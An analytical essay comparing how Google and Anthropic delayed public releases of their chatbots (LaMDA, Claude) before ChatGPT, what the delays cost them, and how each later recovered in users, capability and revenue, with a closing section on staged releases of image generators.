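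The app limited these users to three demonstrations, as Google (2022) explained when it extended the app to New Zealand. Users could name a place and explore it in imagination, have LaMDA break a task into steps, or talk with it only about dogs. Google's testers had tried to provoke bad answers and found that the model could still stereotype people by gender or culture. The company added filters, which it said had reduced the risk but not removed it.

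Tight control also limited what Google could learn. At the launch, Pichai said Google needed people to try the technology and give feedback, BigDATAwire reported. But Deborah Raji, a researcher who audits AI systems, objected that outsiders would get a skewed picture of LaMDA if Google decided which requests they could make.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with no such limits on subject. More than a million people had used it within six days, according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?* (Carpenter, 2022).

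In mid-December Google employees asked at a staff meeting whether the company had missed its chance. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. They worried that users who saw a Google chatbot make a bad mistake might trust its other products less, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*. Dean also mentioned bias, toxicity and the tendency of such systems to make things up. He said Google wanted to put language models into more prominent products, but that it was "super important we get this right".

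By 22 December Google was greatly expanding its work on chatbots, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022). Android Authority reported that managers had declared a "code red" and that Pichai had pulled teams off other projects to build AI products.

Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented its new Bing. In a promotional example, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Employees questioned Pichai about his plans at another meeting in early March, after what Mollman (2023) called a "demoralizing" demonstration.

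Bard opened to people on a waiting list on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT. Google could respond that quickly because it had kept developing its chatbot while holding back its release. Bard's first version ran on LaMDA.

### Why Google waited

Statements from before ChatGPT's release are the most useful evidence of Google's motives, because the people who made them didn't know how much the delay would matter. The concerns they raised were consistent. In 2020 Adiwardana and Luong named safety and bias. In May 2021 Google's *LaMDA* added factual accuracy, and warned that such models could pick up biases, repeat hateful speech or spread misleading information. Tests in 2022 found these faults. Google had an interest in presenting its delay as responsible, but people who had wanted a release confirmed its explanation. Nemade and unnamed colleagues of De Freitas and Shazeer said that executives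 had cited the safety and fairness standards when refusing a release.

Google's concern about its reputation predated the staff meeting of December 2022, where it became public. That month, Nemade said that Google "thinks a lot about how something can damage its reputation", according to TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*. Shazeer later agreed, telling the investment firm a16z in an interview that there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". His account is hard to doubt because it matches what Pichai and Dean had told their own staff, although by then he was running a start-up and had an interest in making large companies look slow.

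Safety and reputation are hard to separate, because a racist answer both harms the person who reads it and embarrasses the company, but Google's response to ChatGPT helps to distinguish them. LaMDA can't have become much safer in three months, yet Google went from refusing to release it to announcing Bard. Google told reporters, in an account carried by Fox Business, that it often reassessed its conditions for releasing products, and that there was now so much excitement that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. ChatGPT's launch had made it embarrassing to have no chatbot, which would change a standard based on reputation but not one based only on harm to users.

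This explanation includes the memory of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew after users goaded it into praising Hitler. Kantrowitz reports in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* that Nemade, in an October 2023 interview, named Tay and a general fear of bad publicity as the main obstacles to releasing LaMDA. Nemade was speaking in hindsight, but journalists had already brought up Tay in earlier coverage of Google's chatbots. MIT Technology Review did so when Google announced Meena, and Quartz did when Google announced AI Test Kitchen.

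A less flattering explanation is that Google withheld its chatbots because they threatened its search advertising. Fox Business, citing current and former employees, reported that executives feared for Google's reputation, because a bad chatbot could make people trust its search results less. TheWrap argued in December 2022 that a good chatbot would draw people away from Google's search advertisements (the replacement effect), but this was its own analysis and cited no one inside the company.

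In 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of DeepMind who had left Google before ChatGPT appeared, said that about half of the people involved had wanted to release LaMDA. The others worried about safety and the effect on the search business, ITC.ua reported. By then Suleyman ran the AI division of Microsoft, a competitor. Google's behavior fits the second form of the argument only partly. It had already released a free voice assistant that answered questions without showing a page of results, and by early 2022 its search team was testing AI-written answers internally. Fear of losing advertising revenue may have made it easier to refuse a release, but there is little evidence that it caused the refusal.

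Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave two explanations in December 2025. He said Google had invested too little in computing power after its researchers published the transformer in 2017, and was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things", according to the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025). Only the second explains why LaMDA stayed private, because Google had already built the model, and at 137 billion parameters it was not much smaller than OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion). Underinvestment may explain why Google had nothing to match GPT-4 when OpenAI released it in March 2023.

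Shazeer gave a similar account from inside Google. Business Insider reported that he thought the company had weighed the risks against "how much you have to gain", and did not expect a chatbot to become popular enough to justify them. If he was right, Google was cautious partly because it underestimated demand, and it might have accepted the same risks for a product it expected hundreds of millions of people to use.

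Pichai says Google did not release its chatbot because it was not good enough. In October 2025 he said it still had many problems and that people would not have accepted such a product from Google. He added that in a different world Google would probably have launched it "a few months down the line", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. In April 2026 he described the internal version as "a lot more toxic", PPC Land reported.

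The published tests support him on LaMDA's faults, although they compared LaMDA with people, not with ChatGPT, which also made things up. His claim that Google was about to launch anyway has less support. Neither he nor Dean is known to have promised employees a public chatbot at the December meeting, and a company with a launch already planned would not have needed to move whole teams. Nemade told Kantrowitz that Google would have kept the technology to itself if OpenAI had not forced it to act, but Nemade had left the project in 2020, so this was his opinion rather than a firsthand account.

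Others thought Google had held back the better product. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google dismissed in 2022 after he claimed that LaMDA was sentient, told TheWrap that the model would "smoke ChatGPT". Suleyman called it "ChatGPT before ChatGPT", according to ITPro. Bard, the nearest thing to a public test of these claims, did not support them. Google replaced LaMDA with a newer model, PaLM 2, within two months of opening Bard. The test was not quite fair, since Bard had started with a smaller version of LaMDA, but Fortune (2023) also reported that a Google model produced dull sentences full of clichés when used as a writing tool.

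The choice between these explanations affects how much of Google's later trouble counts as a cost of caution.

| Explanation | Who gave it by December 2022 | Who gave it later | What caution cost, if this is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and fairness | Google's researchers | Nemade, 2023 | Whatever Google lost by waiting |
| Reputation, including the memory of Tay | Pichai, Dean and Nemade | Shazeer and Nemade, 2023 | The same, but a company with no name to protect would not have paid it |
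| Threat to search advertising | Journalists | Suleyman, 2025 | Less, because the delay also protected revenue |
| Too little investment | No one quoted here | Brin, 2025 | Less, because Google would have trailed GPT-4 anyway |
| A product that was not good enough | Google's researchers, in part | Pichai, 2025 and 2026 | Little, because an early launch might have failed |

Concern for its reputation is the best-supported explanation for Google's delay. Executives gave that reason at the time, the people they had refused agreed, and it explains why Google changed its mind so fast. The safety problems were real and increased the risk to Google's reputation, so the delay was more than a public relations decision. But Google had not committed to withholding an unsafe system regardless of what competitors did.

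### What the delay cost

Google lost the chance to introduce most people to chatbots. It could have offered LaMDA to the 500 million people who used Assistant each month, while OpenAI had to build an audience from nothing. We can't know how many would have kept using it. Most of them used Assistant for things like checking the weather, and a bad experience could have driven them away. But Goldman (2025) observed in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that three years later many people treated ChatGPT as another word for AI.

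Google lost much less revenue to ChatGPT than the alarm of December 2022 suggested. OpenAI expected nearly $10 billion of revenue from ChatGPT in 2025, according to Goldman. Alphabet took in $113.8 billion in the last three months of that year, compared with nearly $283 billion in the whole of 2022. Even if all of ChatGPT's revenue for the year would otherwise have gone to Google, the loss would have been less than a tenth of Alphabet's revenue for that one quarter. ChatGPT may also have taken some searches that Google would have earned money from, but not enough to stop Alphabet's revenue growing.

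The loss of staff is the easiest setback to connect with the delay, because the people who left gave the delay as their reason. De Freitas and Shazeer told colleagues they were frustrated that they couldn't get their chatbot to the public, and Suleyman has said he was frustrated that he couldn't launch LaMDA while at Google. In 2024 Google paid more than $2 billion to bring back Shazeer and part of the Character.AI team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). That overstates the cost of losing Shazeer, since the payment covered more than his services, but it does show how much Google came to value people who had left over a product it later released.

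Shazeer told Fast Company that Google had developed much of the technology behind large language models and that bringing it back there was "the right thing to do". He became one of the leaders of Gemini, the family of models that succeeded LaMDA and PaLM, and was widely credited with helping it close the gap with ChatGPT, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?*. In June 2026, about two years after his return, he left for OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for Google DeepMind's work on proteins, announced that he was joining Anthropic. Google was releasing its models promptly by then, so frustration over withheld products is an unlikely reason for either departure.

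The loss in capability is harder to blame on the delay. Google released its first Gemini model in December 2023, nine months after GPT-4, and the model did not beat GPT-4's ECI score. Google did not hold the ECI record until March 2025, 28 months after ChatGPT's launch. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before it launched ChatGPT. Releasing LaMDA earlier would have given Google more feedback and perhaps more urgency, but it would not by itself have produced a rival to GPT-4. Building one required the investment in computing that Brin says Google did not make.

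### How Google recovered

In April 2023 Google merged its two AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis runs. Hassabis said that even Google did not have enough computing power for two frontier projects (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). He also wanted to restore what he called the "shipping culture" of Google's earlier years, which meant releasing products quickly and taking calculated risks. Co-founder Sergey Brin, who had stepped back from daily work in 2019, returned and worked on the Gemini models himself.

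The first results were poor. The early Gemini models drew complaints about historically inaccurate images and text, and Google admitted it had "missed the mark", as Goldman recounts. Some users of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google placed above search results in May 2024, got advice to eat glue and rocks.

These were the kinds of mistakes that Pichai and Dean had feared in 2022, and they did no lasting damage to Google's business. The fear may still have been reasonable in 2022, because by 2024 people had used chatbots for over a year and knew that they made mistakes. TheWrap had predicted in December 2022 that ChatGPT would draw criticism that would otherwise have fallen on Google, and that its faults would teach people to be skeptical. Pichai later said that ChatGPT's launch had excited him because "the window had shifted". If so, Google benefited from going second, because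 users forgave errors that might have hurt it more in 2021.

Google was still behind at the end of 2024. That December, Pichai told employees that there was "some work to do in 2025 to close the gap" on the Gemini app, and that winning more consumers for it would be the company's main focus that year (Ma, 2024, *Google CEO urges employees to move faster and ‘stay scrappy’*).

Three months later Gemini 2.5 Pro took the ECI record, scoring about two points above OpenAI's o1. It led for 22 days, from its public release on 25 March (Epoch dates it six days later) until OpenAI released o3. Google regained the record on 18 November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored nearly three points above GPT-5 Pro, and kept it for 23 days. Google had therefore caught up with the best released models but not pulled ahead of them, and it set none of the next five records.

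OpenAI's reaction is further evidence that Google recovered. On 1 December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" of his own and delayed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT, Goldman reported. He had already warned employees to expect "rough vibes" because of Google's progress. Investors had changed their minds about Google too, and Alphabet's shares rose by about 65% in 2025, according to Lichtenberg.

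Google recovered many of its lost users but did not regain the lead. Gemini had 650 million monthly users in October 2025, while OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. Anyone who uses ChatGPT in a given week also counts as a user for that month, so its monthly total must have been at least 800 million and was probably well above it. Gemini therefore had at most about four-fifths as many monthly users as ChatGPT. Both figures are the companies' own counts, and neither measures how often people used the product or whether they paid for it.

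Gemini reached 650 million users before Gemini 3 came out and set the capability record in November, so the record cannot explain that number. A more likely cause is an image generator nicknamed Nano Banana, which spread widely online from August 2025. Most people seem to have come for a popular feature, or because Google made Gemini easy to reach, rather than because it was the most capable model.

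### Chips, cash and distribution

In December 2025, Brin gave much of the credit for the recovery to things Google had built long before ChatGPT. Google had designed its own AI chips for about 12 years, owned data centers on a scale that few others had, and had employed leading neural network researchers since the early days of Google Brain. Pichai gave a similar account, describing a "full-stack approach" in which Google made everything from the chips to the finished products.

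Google's spending is far beyond a start-up's reach. Alphabet's yearly capital spending grew from $30 billion to a planned $175–185 billion for 2026, most of it for AI, PPC Land reported. Bringing back Shazeer and his colleagues cost about $2.7 billion, according to press reports, or about 1.5% of the 2026 figure. Search advertising also funded the work, so Google could trail OpenAI for two years without needing anyone's permission to continue.

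But Google had all of these advantages in 2023 and 2024, when it was behind, so they alone cannot explain why it caught up in 2025 and not earlier. The merger is the most likely additional cause, because it put the company's best researchers and computing power behind one family of models. Brin told his Stanford audience that better algorithms had contributed more to AI's progress over the past decade than larger computers had.

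Other companies' results also suggest that chips and cash matter less for capability than Google's recovery implies. Anthropic had no chips of its own and no search business, but it took the ECI record by a very small margin with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, a year before Google did. Meta and Microsoft had money and enormous numbers of users, but neither ever took the record. A smaller company could therefore catch up in capability if it raised enough money from investors and rented enough computing power.

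Catching up in users is different because Google could reach people through its existing search engine, which no start-up can do. Google put Gemini 3 into search on the day of release, and by April 2026 AI Overviews alone reached 1.5 billion people, according to PPC Land. These people were searching on Google as they had before, and an AI model now wrote part of the page. They had not chosen Gemini over ChatGPT.

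At the October 2025 event, Pichai recalled that YouTube "came out of nowhere" while Google was working on video search, and that Instagram had similarly surprised Facebook. Both established companies recovered by buying the newcomer, Google in 2006 and Facebook in 2012. Google could hardly have bought OpenAI, which already had Microsoft as its main investor, so it had to build a competitor. Even with its advantages as a late developer, Google took about three years to approach ChatGPT's number of users.

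## Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022

Google had search advertising revenue to support it through a late start, but Anthropic was not yet selling anything in April 2022. It had about 40 employees and $580 million of new funding, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. That summer it finished training a chatbot called Claude and decided not to release it. If delaying a release puts a developer at a disadvantage, waiting should have hurt Anthropic more than it hurt Google.

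### From the first Claude to Claude 2

Perrigo dates the decision to about three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, or around the end of August. Anthropic kept testing the model internally and released it on 14 March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4 and a week before Google opened Bard to the public.

Most people still could not use Claude directly. Anthropic first gave access to partners such as Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo and to users it had approved. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported that the general public got access only with Claude 2, on 11 July 2023. ChatGPT had come out 223 days earlier.

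Fear of starting a race can explain only the three months of delay before ChatGPT. After OpenAI's launch started the race, Anthropic still took three and a half months to offer Claude to selected users and almost four more to open it to everyone. It had fewer than 200 employees even in late 2023 and had never run a consumer product. Anthropic probably lost some ground to ChatGPT because it was unprepared, rather than because it held back a product that was ready to sell.

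Claims about how good the 2022 model was come from Anthropic. Perrigo writes that the team was in awe of it and that Amodei had never seen a chatbot so powerful. In March 2023 Anthropic said it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed, which implies that the model had been well ahead of them in 2022. Outsiders could not check this in 2022, and Anthropic had several more months to improve Claude before they could try it.

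There is better evidence that the chatbot existed than there is for Anthropic's reasons for waiting, which only the people who made the decision can vouch for. People in AI safety circles were discussing demonstrations of the chatbot by March 2023, and former OpenAI employees have told reporters that their leaders heard about it before launching ChatGPT. Neither group had an obvious reason to invent it.

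### Amodei's two accounts

Amodei gave Perrigo his first detailed account of the decision in May 2024. He had worried about what Claude might do once it was public, and he wanted to avoid a race to build larger and more dangerous systems. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he said, but added that it was "not totally clear-cut". Perrigo estimated that the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but did not explain how he reached that estimate.

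In February 2026 Amodei repeated his account on an Indian podcast, as reported by NDTV. He again gave the arms race as the reason, and said that an early release might have left Anthropic too little time to build such systems safely. He was more definite than before about the results, saying that the world "probably" gained a few months and that Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". He also called the situation a "one-time overhang", meaning that for a short period a few companies knew how powerful the models were and the public did not. If that could happen only once, the decision does not set a precedent that Anthropic would have to follow with later models.

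The two accounts agree on the facts and the main motive. But in 2024 Amodei was unsure whether waiting had been right, while in 2026 he seemed surer that it had been and focused on what Anthropic had lost by it. Both accounts also suit the company, because Claude clearly trailed ChatGPT among consumers by 2026, and blaming caution for that makes Anthropic look better than blaming its product.

The March 2023 statement is the closest of the three to the event, and it already described the delay as deliberate. But ChatGPT had been out for three months by then, so even this explanation came after Anthropic knew what launching a chatbot could do for a company. None of the three statements is based on a document from the summer of 2022.

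Still, Anthropic's case is better evidence of a safety motive than Google's, because Anthropic had no established business or famous name to protect. But it may not have known how much it was giving up. Amodei told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, that when the company began "we didn’t have any idea about how we would make money", so it probably did not expect to lose billions by waiting a few months. It had also just raised enough to keep going, mostly from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, which invested $500 million. The decision therefore looks like a larger sacrifice now than it probably did in 2022. Amodei's comparison with the prisoner's dilemma may fit less well for this reason, since both players in that game know the payoffs before they choose.

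### Whether waiting slowed the race

ChatGPT appeared about three months after Anthropic decided to wait, so the decision can have delayed the public race by roughly three months at most. Amodei's "few months" is close to that limit, and it depends on Claude causing as much excitement in August as ChatGPT did in November. That is possible, but few people had heard of Anthropic, and it would have needed enough computing power to serve a sudden influx of users. A quieter launch would have started a smaller race, so waiting would have gained less time.

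The decision could not have slowed the development of new models much. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, the same month Anthropic was apparently deciding whether to release Claude. Anthropic also kept developing models, and held back only the release.

Claude may have influenced OpenAI even though Anthropic held it back. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times in February 2023 that OpenAI's executives had told staff in mid-November 2022 to release a chatbot within two weeks. Employees had expected to launch GPT-4 first. According to Roose's unnamed sources, some executives worried that a competitor would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready. In November 2023, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI's leaders had heard Anthropic was developing a chatbot.

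Both reports say that OpenAI hurried, partly because of competition, but only the second names Anthropic, and both rely on anonymous sources. In March 2023, between the two reports, a participant in an online discussion of AI safety guessed that a demonstration of Claude had prompted much of the work on ChatGPT, but gave this only about a 30% chance. Roose's sources said OpenAI also wanted user feedback to help improve GPT-4, and it might have launched for that reason alone. News of a rival chatbot probably affected the timing, but it is much less certain that OpenAI would otherwise have waited for GPT-4 before launching ChatGPT.

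If the reports are right, the effect of Anthropic's decision depends on what it would have done instead. Releasing Claude in August 2022 would have started the public race up to three months sooner. If Anthropic had never built Claude, OpenAI might have kept to its plan and launched its first popular chatbot with GPT-4 in March 2023, three and a half months later than it did. Building Claude and letting word get out may therefore have sped up the race by as much as withholding it slowed the race down.

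Secrecy made this worse because OpenAI could hear that Anthropic had a chatbot without hearing that it had decided to keep it private, which would give OpenAI a strong reason to hurry. A believable public commitment might have slowed OpenAI down, as one does in the Chicago model, but Anthropic made none in 2022.

It's also debatable whether delaying a public chatbot by a few months was beneficial. Perrigo observes that ChatGPT alerted regulators to dangers that Amodei had been worrying about for years. A year after deciding to withhold Claude, Amodei testified to the US Senate about AI systems that could cause large-scale destruction. If it took a popular chatbot to get politicians' attention, delaying one also delayed their response. Other critics think Anthropic's existence matters more than the date of one launch, because each frontier model it builds puts pressure on other developers.

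### The dispute over advancing the frontier

Some people in AI safety believed that Anthropic had made a general promise not to push the frontier forward, meaning that it would not release a model better than any already public. One of them wrote in March 2023 that an Anthropic employee had described the aim as staying close to the leading developers, so that the company's safety research remained relevant, without taking the lead itself, which would speed up the race.

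In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which Perrigo calls by some measures the most capable AI system then available to the public. People then argued over whether the company had broken its word. One person who had been closely involved in the field since before Anthropic's founding said they had hardly heard of any such understanding until Claude 3 came out. Another replied that an Anthropic employee had confidently called it widespread in 2022. The response was that staff had certainly talked about being careful with releases, but only as general thoughts about strategy, never as a commitment.

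These are recollections of private conversations, and nobody in the exchange produced a published pledge. Anthropic's statement of March 2023 is firmer evidence. The company said it could deploy Claude now that the gap had narrowed, which implied that a larger gap had been a reason not to. Anthropic was explaining only one decision, though a reader could easily take the statement for a general rule.

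If the ECI is right, Claude 3 would hardly have broken such a rule, because its lead over GPT-4 was negligible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which beat GPT-4o by 1.2 points in June 2024, is a slightly clearer case of a breach. But no one could still believe in the rule after 2024, because Anthropic plainly intended to compete for first place. Amodei saw no contradiction in this. He told Perrigo that it is an "empirical question" how dangerous AI systems will be, and that answering it requires building and studying powerful ones.

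Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a limit based on how dangerous a model is, and it allows the company to release the best model in the world if that model is safe enough. The 2022 decision, by contrast, depended at least partly on how far Claude was ahead of other public systems. A company that follows only this policy has no reason to hold back a safe model to avoid speeding up the race between AI developers.

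Anthropic also had a financial reason to release its best model. Amodei said Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and he expected frontier models to cost about $1 billion each in 2024. If the trend continued, the generation after that would cost $10 billion. Anthropic would have struggled to raise such sums while selling only its second-best model.

### Revenue beside OpenAI's

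Anthropic's sales became public when it prepared to offer shares on the stock market. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports revenue of $41 million for 2023, $386 million for 2024 and $4.59 billion for 2025. Revenue for the first half of 2026 was about $16.3 billion.

OpenAI's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from leaked audited accounts described in TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The journalist Ed Zitron obtained the accounts and the Financial Times verified them, according to Sina's *OpenAI 2025年营收130亿美元 净亏390亿美元* (2026). The 2026 figures are less certain. They come from unnamed people quoted by the Wall Street Journal, according to Wheatley's *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (2026).

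| Booked revenue | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI's revenue for each $1 of Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | no audited figure here | – |
| 2024 | $386 million | $3.7 billion | $9.60 |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $13.07 billion | $2.85 |
| January–March 2026 | about $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion | $1.20 |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | $0.58 |
| First half of 2026 | about $16.3 billion | $12.4 billion | $0.76 |

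Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, about three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. In December 2025, Amodei had called this perhaps the most likely outcome within a year (Fortune, 2026), and it happened in about six months.

Run rates also show OpenAI's lead shrinking, but they make it look smaller at each point. At the end of 2024 OpenAI's run rate was about $6 billion, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples*, and Anthropic's was about $1 billion. A year later OpenAI's had passed $20 billion and Anthropic's was heading for nearly $10 billion. OpenAI's lead therefore fell from six to one to about two to one by run rate, and from nearly ten to one to almost three to one by booked revenue. The run-rate gap is smaller because a run rate exceeds booked revenue by more when a company is growing faster. Comparing one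 company's run rate with the other's booked revenue would be even more misleading. For 2025, OpenAI's run rate was more than four times Anthropic's booked revenue, while Anthropic's run rate was barely a quarter below OpenAI's booked revenue.

OpenAI disputes how Anthropic counts revenue. Amazon and Google resell Claude to their customers and keep a fee, and Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the fee as a cost. OpenAI has told investors and employees that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, according to 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. Anthropic replies that it is the seller in these deals and that accounting rules require it to count them this way.

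The objection does not change the result. The fees came to about $351 million in 2025. If they were subtracted from Anthropic's revenue, OpenAI's revenue that year would be about $3.08 for each dollar of Anthropic's, up from $2.85. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.2 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships. Even if all of that had been fees, its remaining revenue of $13.1 billion would have exceeded OpenAI's.

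Anthropic grew without losing much more money than OpenAI. In 2025 OpenAI spent about $2.60 for each dollar of revenue, and Anthropic spent at least $2.70. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million, while OpenAI's operating margin worsened. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that a funding round in May 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion, above OpenAI for the first time. After its first day of trading that November, Anthropic's market value was $1.75 trillion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*.

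Anthropic's lead may not last. Its revenue growth slowed from almost 150% in the second quarter of 2026 to 45% in the third, when revenue reached $16.8 billion. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it struggled relative to OpenAI in those months, partly because users disliked some of its models and OpenAI's new model was impressive. He expects it to recover. Either way, Anthropic's rank depends on its latest model, so the launch it skipped in 2022 no longer hurts it much.

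### Consumers and businesses

Anthropic caught up but did not win back the market that Amodei says it ceded. Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează* cites an estimate by the web analytics firm Similarweb that Claude's chatbot had about 2% of ChatGPT's consumer traffic in May 2025. At the end of that year, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users and Claude had tens of millions of users in total, according to press estimates that Anthropic has not confirmed. In June 2026, MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* quoted an analyst at the research firm Emarketer who still called Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform."

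The two companies earn their money from different people. In September 2025 individuals provided 70% of OpenAI's revenue, while businesses provided 85% of Anthropic's, according to Weber and Renbarger (2025), in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap*. Applying these shares to the whole year's booked revenue gives a rough split:

| Estimated revenue, 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
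|---|---|---|
| From individuals | $9.1 billion | $0.7 billion |
| From businesses | $3.9 billion | $3.9 billion |

The shares may have changed during the year, but the estimate for Anthropic fits its prospectus, which reports subscription revenue of $789 million, including business subscriptions. On these figures, Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI among businesses by 2025, and nearly all of OpenAI's remaining lead came from consumers.

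This makes it possible to check Perrigo's "billions". If an early launch had won Anthropic a quarter of the consumer revenue that OpenAI earned in 2025, the gain would have been about $2.3 billion in one year, or half of Anthropic's actual sales. So the estimate is reasonable if being first would have given Anthropic a large share of ChatGPT's audience. But Google also started late and failed to take the lead from ChatGPT, despite having far better access to consumers, and nobody knows whether a firm of 50 people that started early could have held such a lead for three years.

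In a Menlo Ventures survey, Anthropic had about a third of the enterprise market, OpenAI 25% and Google about 20%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and gains if people think Claude is winning. OpenAI called the numbers unreliable and pointed out that it had more than a million business customers, while Anthropic claimed 300,000. Customer counts don't settle who leads the market either, because one bank can spend more than a thousand small firms combined.

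The companies' reports to their own investors are harder to dismiss. According to Kahn, in summer 2025 Anthropic reported $3.1 billion in revenue from its programming interface, which other firms use to build Claude into their products, and OpenAI reported $2.9 billion from its own. These figures must have been run rates or forecasts, since Anthropic's total revenue in the first half of that year was only $1.16 billion. They still support the survey's main finding, that Anthropic had passed OpenAI among companies that build on AI models.

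### Coding models and cloud partners

Kahn reports that some business customers preferred Claude because they considered it more secure, but he concludes that Claude won business customers largely by doing their work better, above all in programming. Claude led most public coding benchmarks until late 2025. The design company Figma built its first AI features on OpenAI's models but later chose Claude for a product that turns written instructions into working apps, because Claude wrote better code. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, began using Claude for spreadsheets and presentations in its office software.

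Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $2 billion at the end of March and $3 billion at the end of May. Claude Code, its own tool for programmers, first appeared in February and became generally available only in May, so it can't have produced much of the first billion dollars of growth. That growth probably came from firms that had already put Claude into coding products, such as Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

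Two customers, not named in the prospectus, each provided 12% of revenue in 2025, or about $550 million. By the third quarter of 2026, the five largest accounts provided about 21% of revenue, down from 36% at the start of the year, according to The Indian Express. Existing customers were also spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. About 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use, so a company that gave its programmers an AI agent could multiply its bill without signing a new contract.

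Anthropic did not need to release a chatbot early for any of this to happen. In 2022 there was hardly a market for AI that could write whole programs, and when one appeared, ChatGPT's fame among consumers helped OpenAI little. Most of the eventual customers were still undecided, which is a condition Pichai's argument about latecomers depends on.

Anthropic also relied on larger companies to reach customers. The share of its revenue that came through cloud providers grew every year:

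| Period | Share sold through cloud partners | Cloud sales | Anthropic's direct sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11% | about $5 million | about $36 million |
| 2024 | 32% | about $124 million | about $262 million |
| 2025 | 47% | $2.16 billion | about $2.4 billion |
| First half of 2026 | 48% | about $7.8 billion | about $8.5 billion |

The dollar figures for most years can be calculated from the percentages. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* gives the share for 2026, which includes sales through Microsoft. Customers already had accounts with these companies, so they could add Claude to their existing bills. In 2025 the partners kept about 16 cents of every dollar, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

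Anthropic's cloud sales grew about seventeenfold in 2025, but its direct sales also grew about ninefold. In the first half of 2026, its direct sales alone equaled more than two-thirds of OpenAI's total revenue. Some customers who bought Claude through Amazon or Google would presumably have bought it from Anthropic if they had to. The partners' sales networks explain much of the speed of Anthropic's recovery, and perhaps why it overtook OpenAI as early as 2026, but it would have come close to OpenAI's revenue without them.

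Amazon's and Google's money and computers were harder to replace. In September 2023, Amazon promised to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, whose sales for that whole year were $41 million. It has since invested about $18 billion. Amazon and Google also supplied the data centers where Anthropic trained its models. Both wanted a strong AI company among their cloud customers, and Amazon had no leading model of its own. Amazon made its first commitment ten months after ChatGPT set off a rush of investment in AI, so the rush that Anthropic had tried not to start helped fund its recovery.

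## Staged releases of image, voice and video generators

Google and Anthropic held back chatbots while OpenAI released one, but the companies differed in so many other ways that the effect of waiting is hard to isolate. Image, voice and video generators allow closer comparisons. In each market, several developers built similar systems within months of one another, and some withheld theirs for fear of misuse while others sold theirs. The products still differed in price and quality, so these comparisons are not controlled experiments.

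### Images

OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, which turns a written description into a picture, on 6 April 2022. It first gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, and in May began adding 1,000 users a week, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). On 20 July the company started inviting a million people from its waiting list and selling extra requests at $15 for 115, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022). It removed the waiting list on 28 September, 175 days after the announcement. OpenAI said months of real use had helped it strengthen its filters against sexual and violent pictures and find new ways to detect misuse.

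Google was more cautious. It announced two image generators, Imagen on 23 May and Parti on 22 June, and released neither. Google Research's *Imagen* reports that in Google's own tests, people who compared pictures side by side preferred Imagen's to DALL·E 2's. Imagen also scored better on a standard measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones, with 7.27 against DALL·E 2's 10.39 (lower is better).

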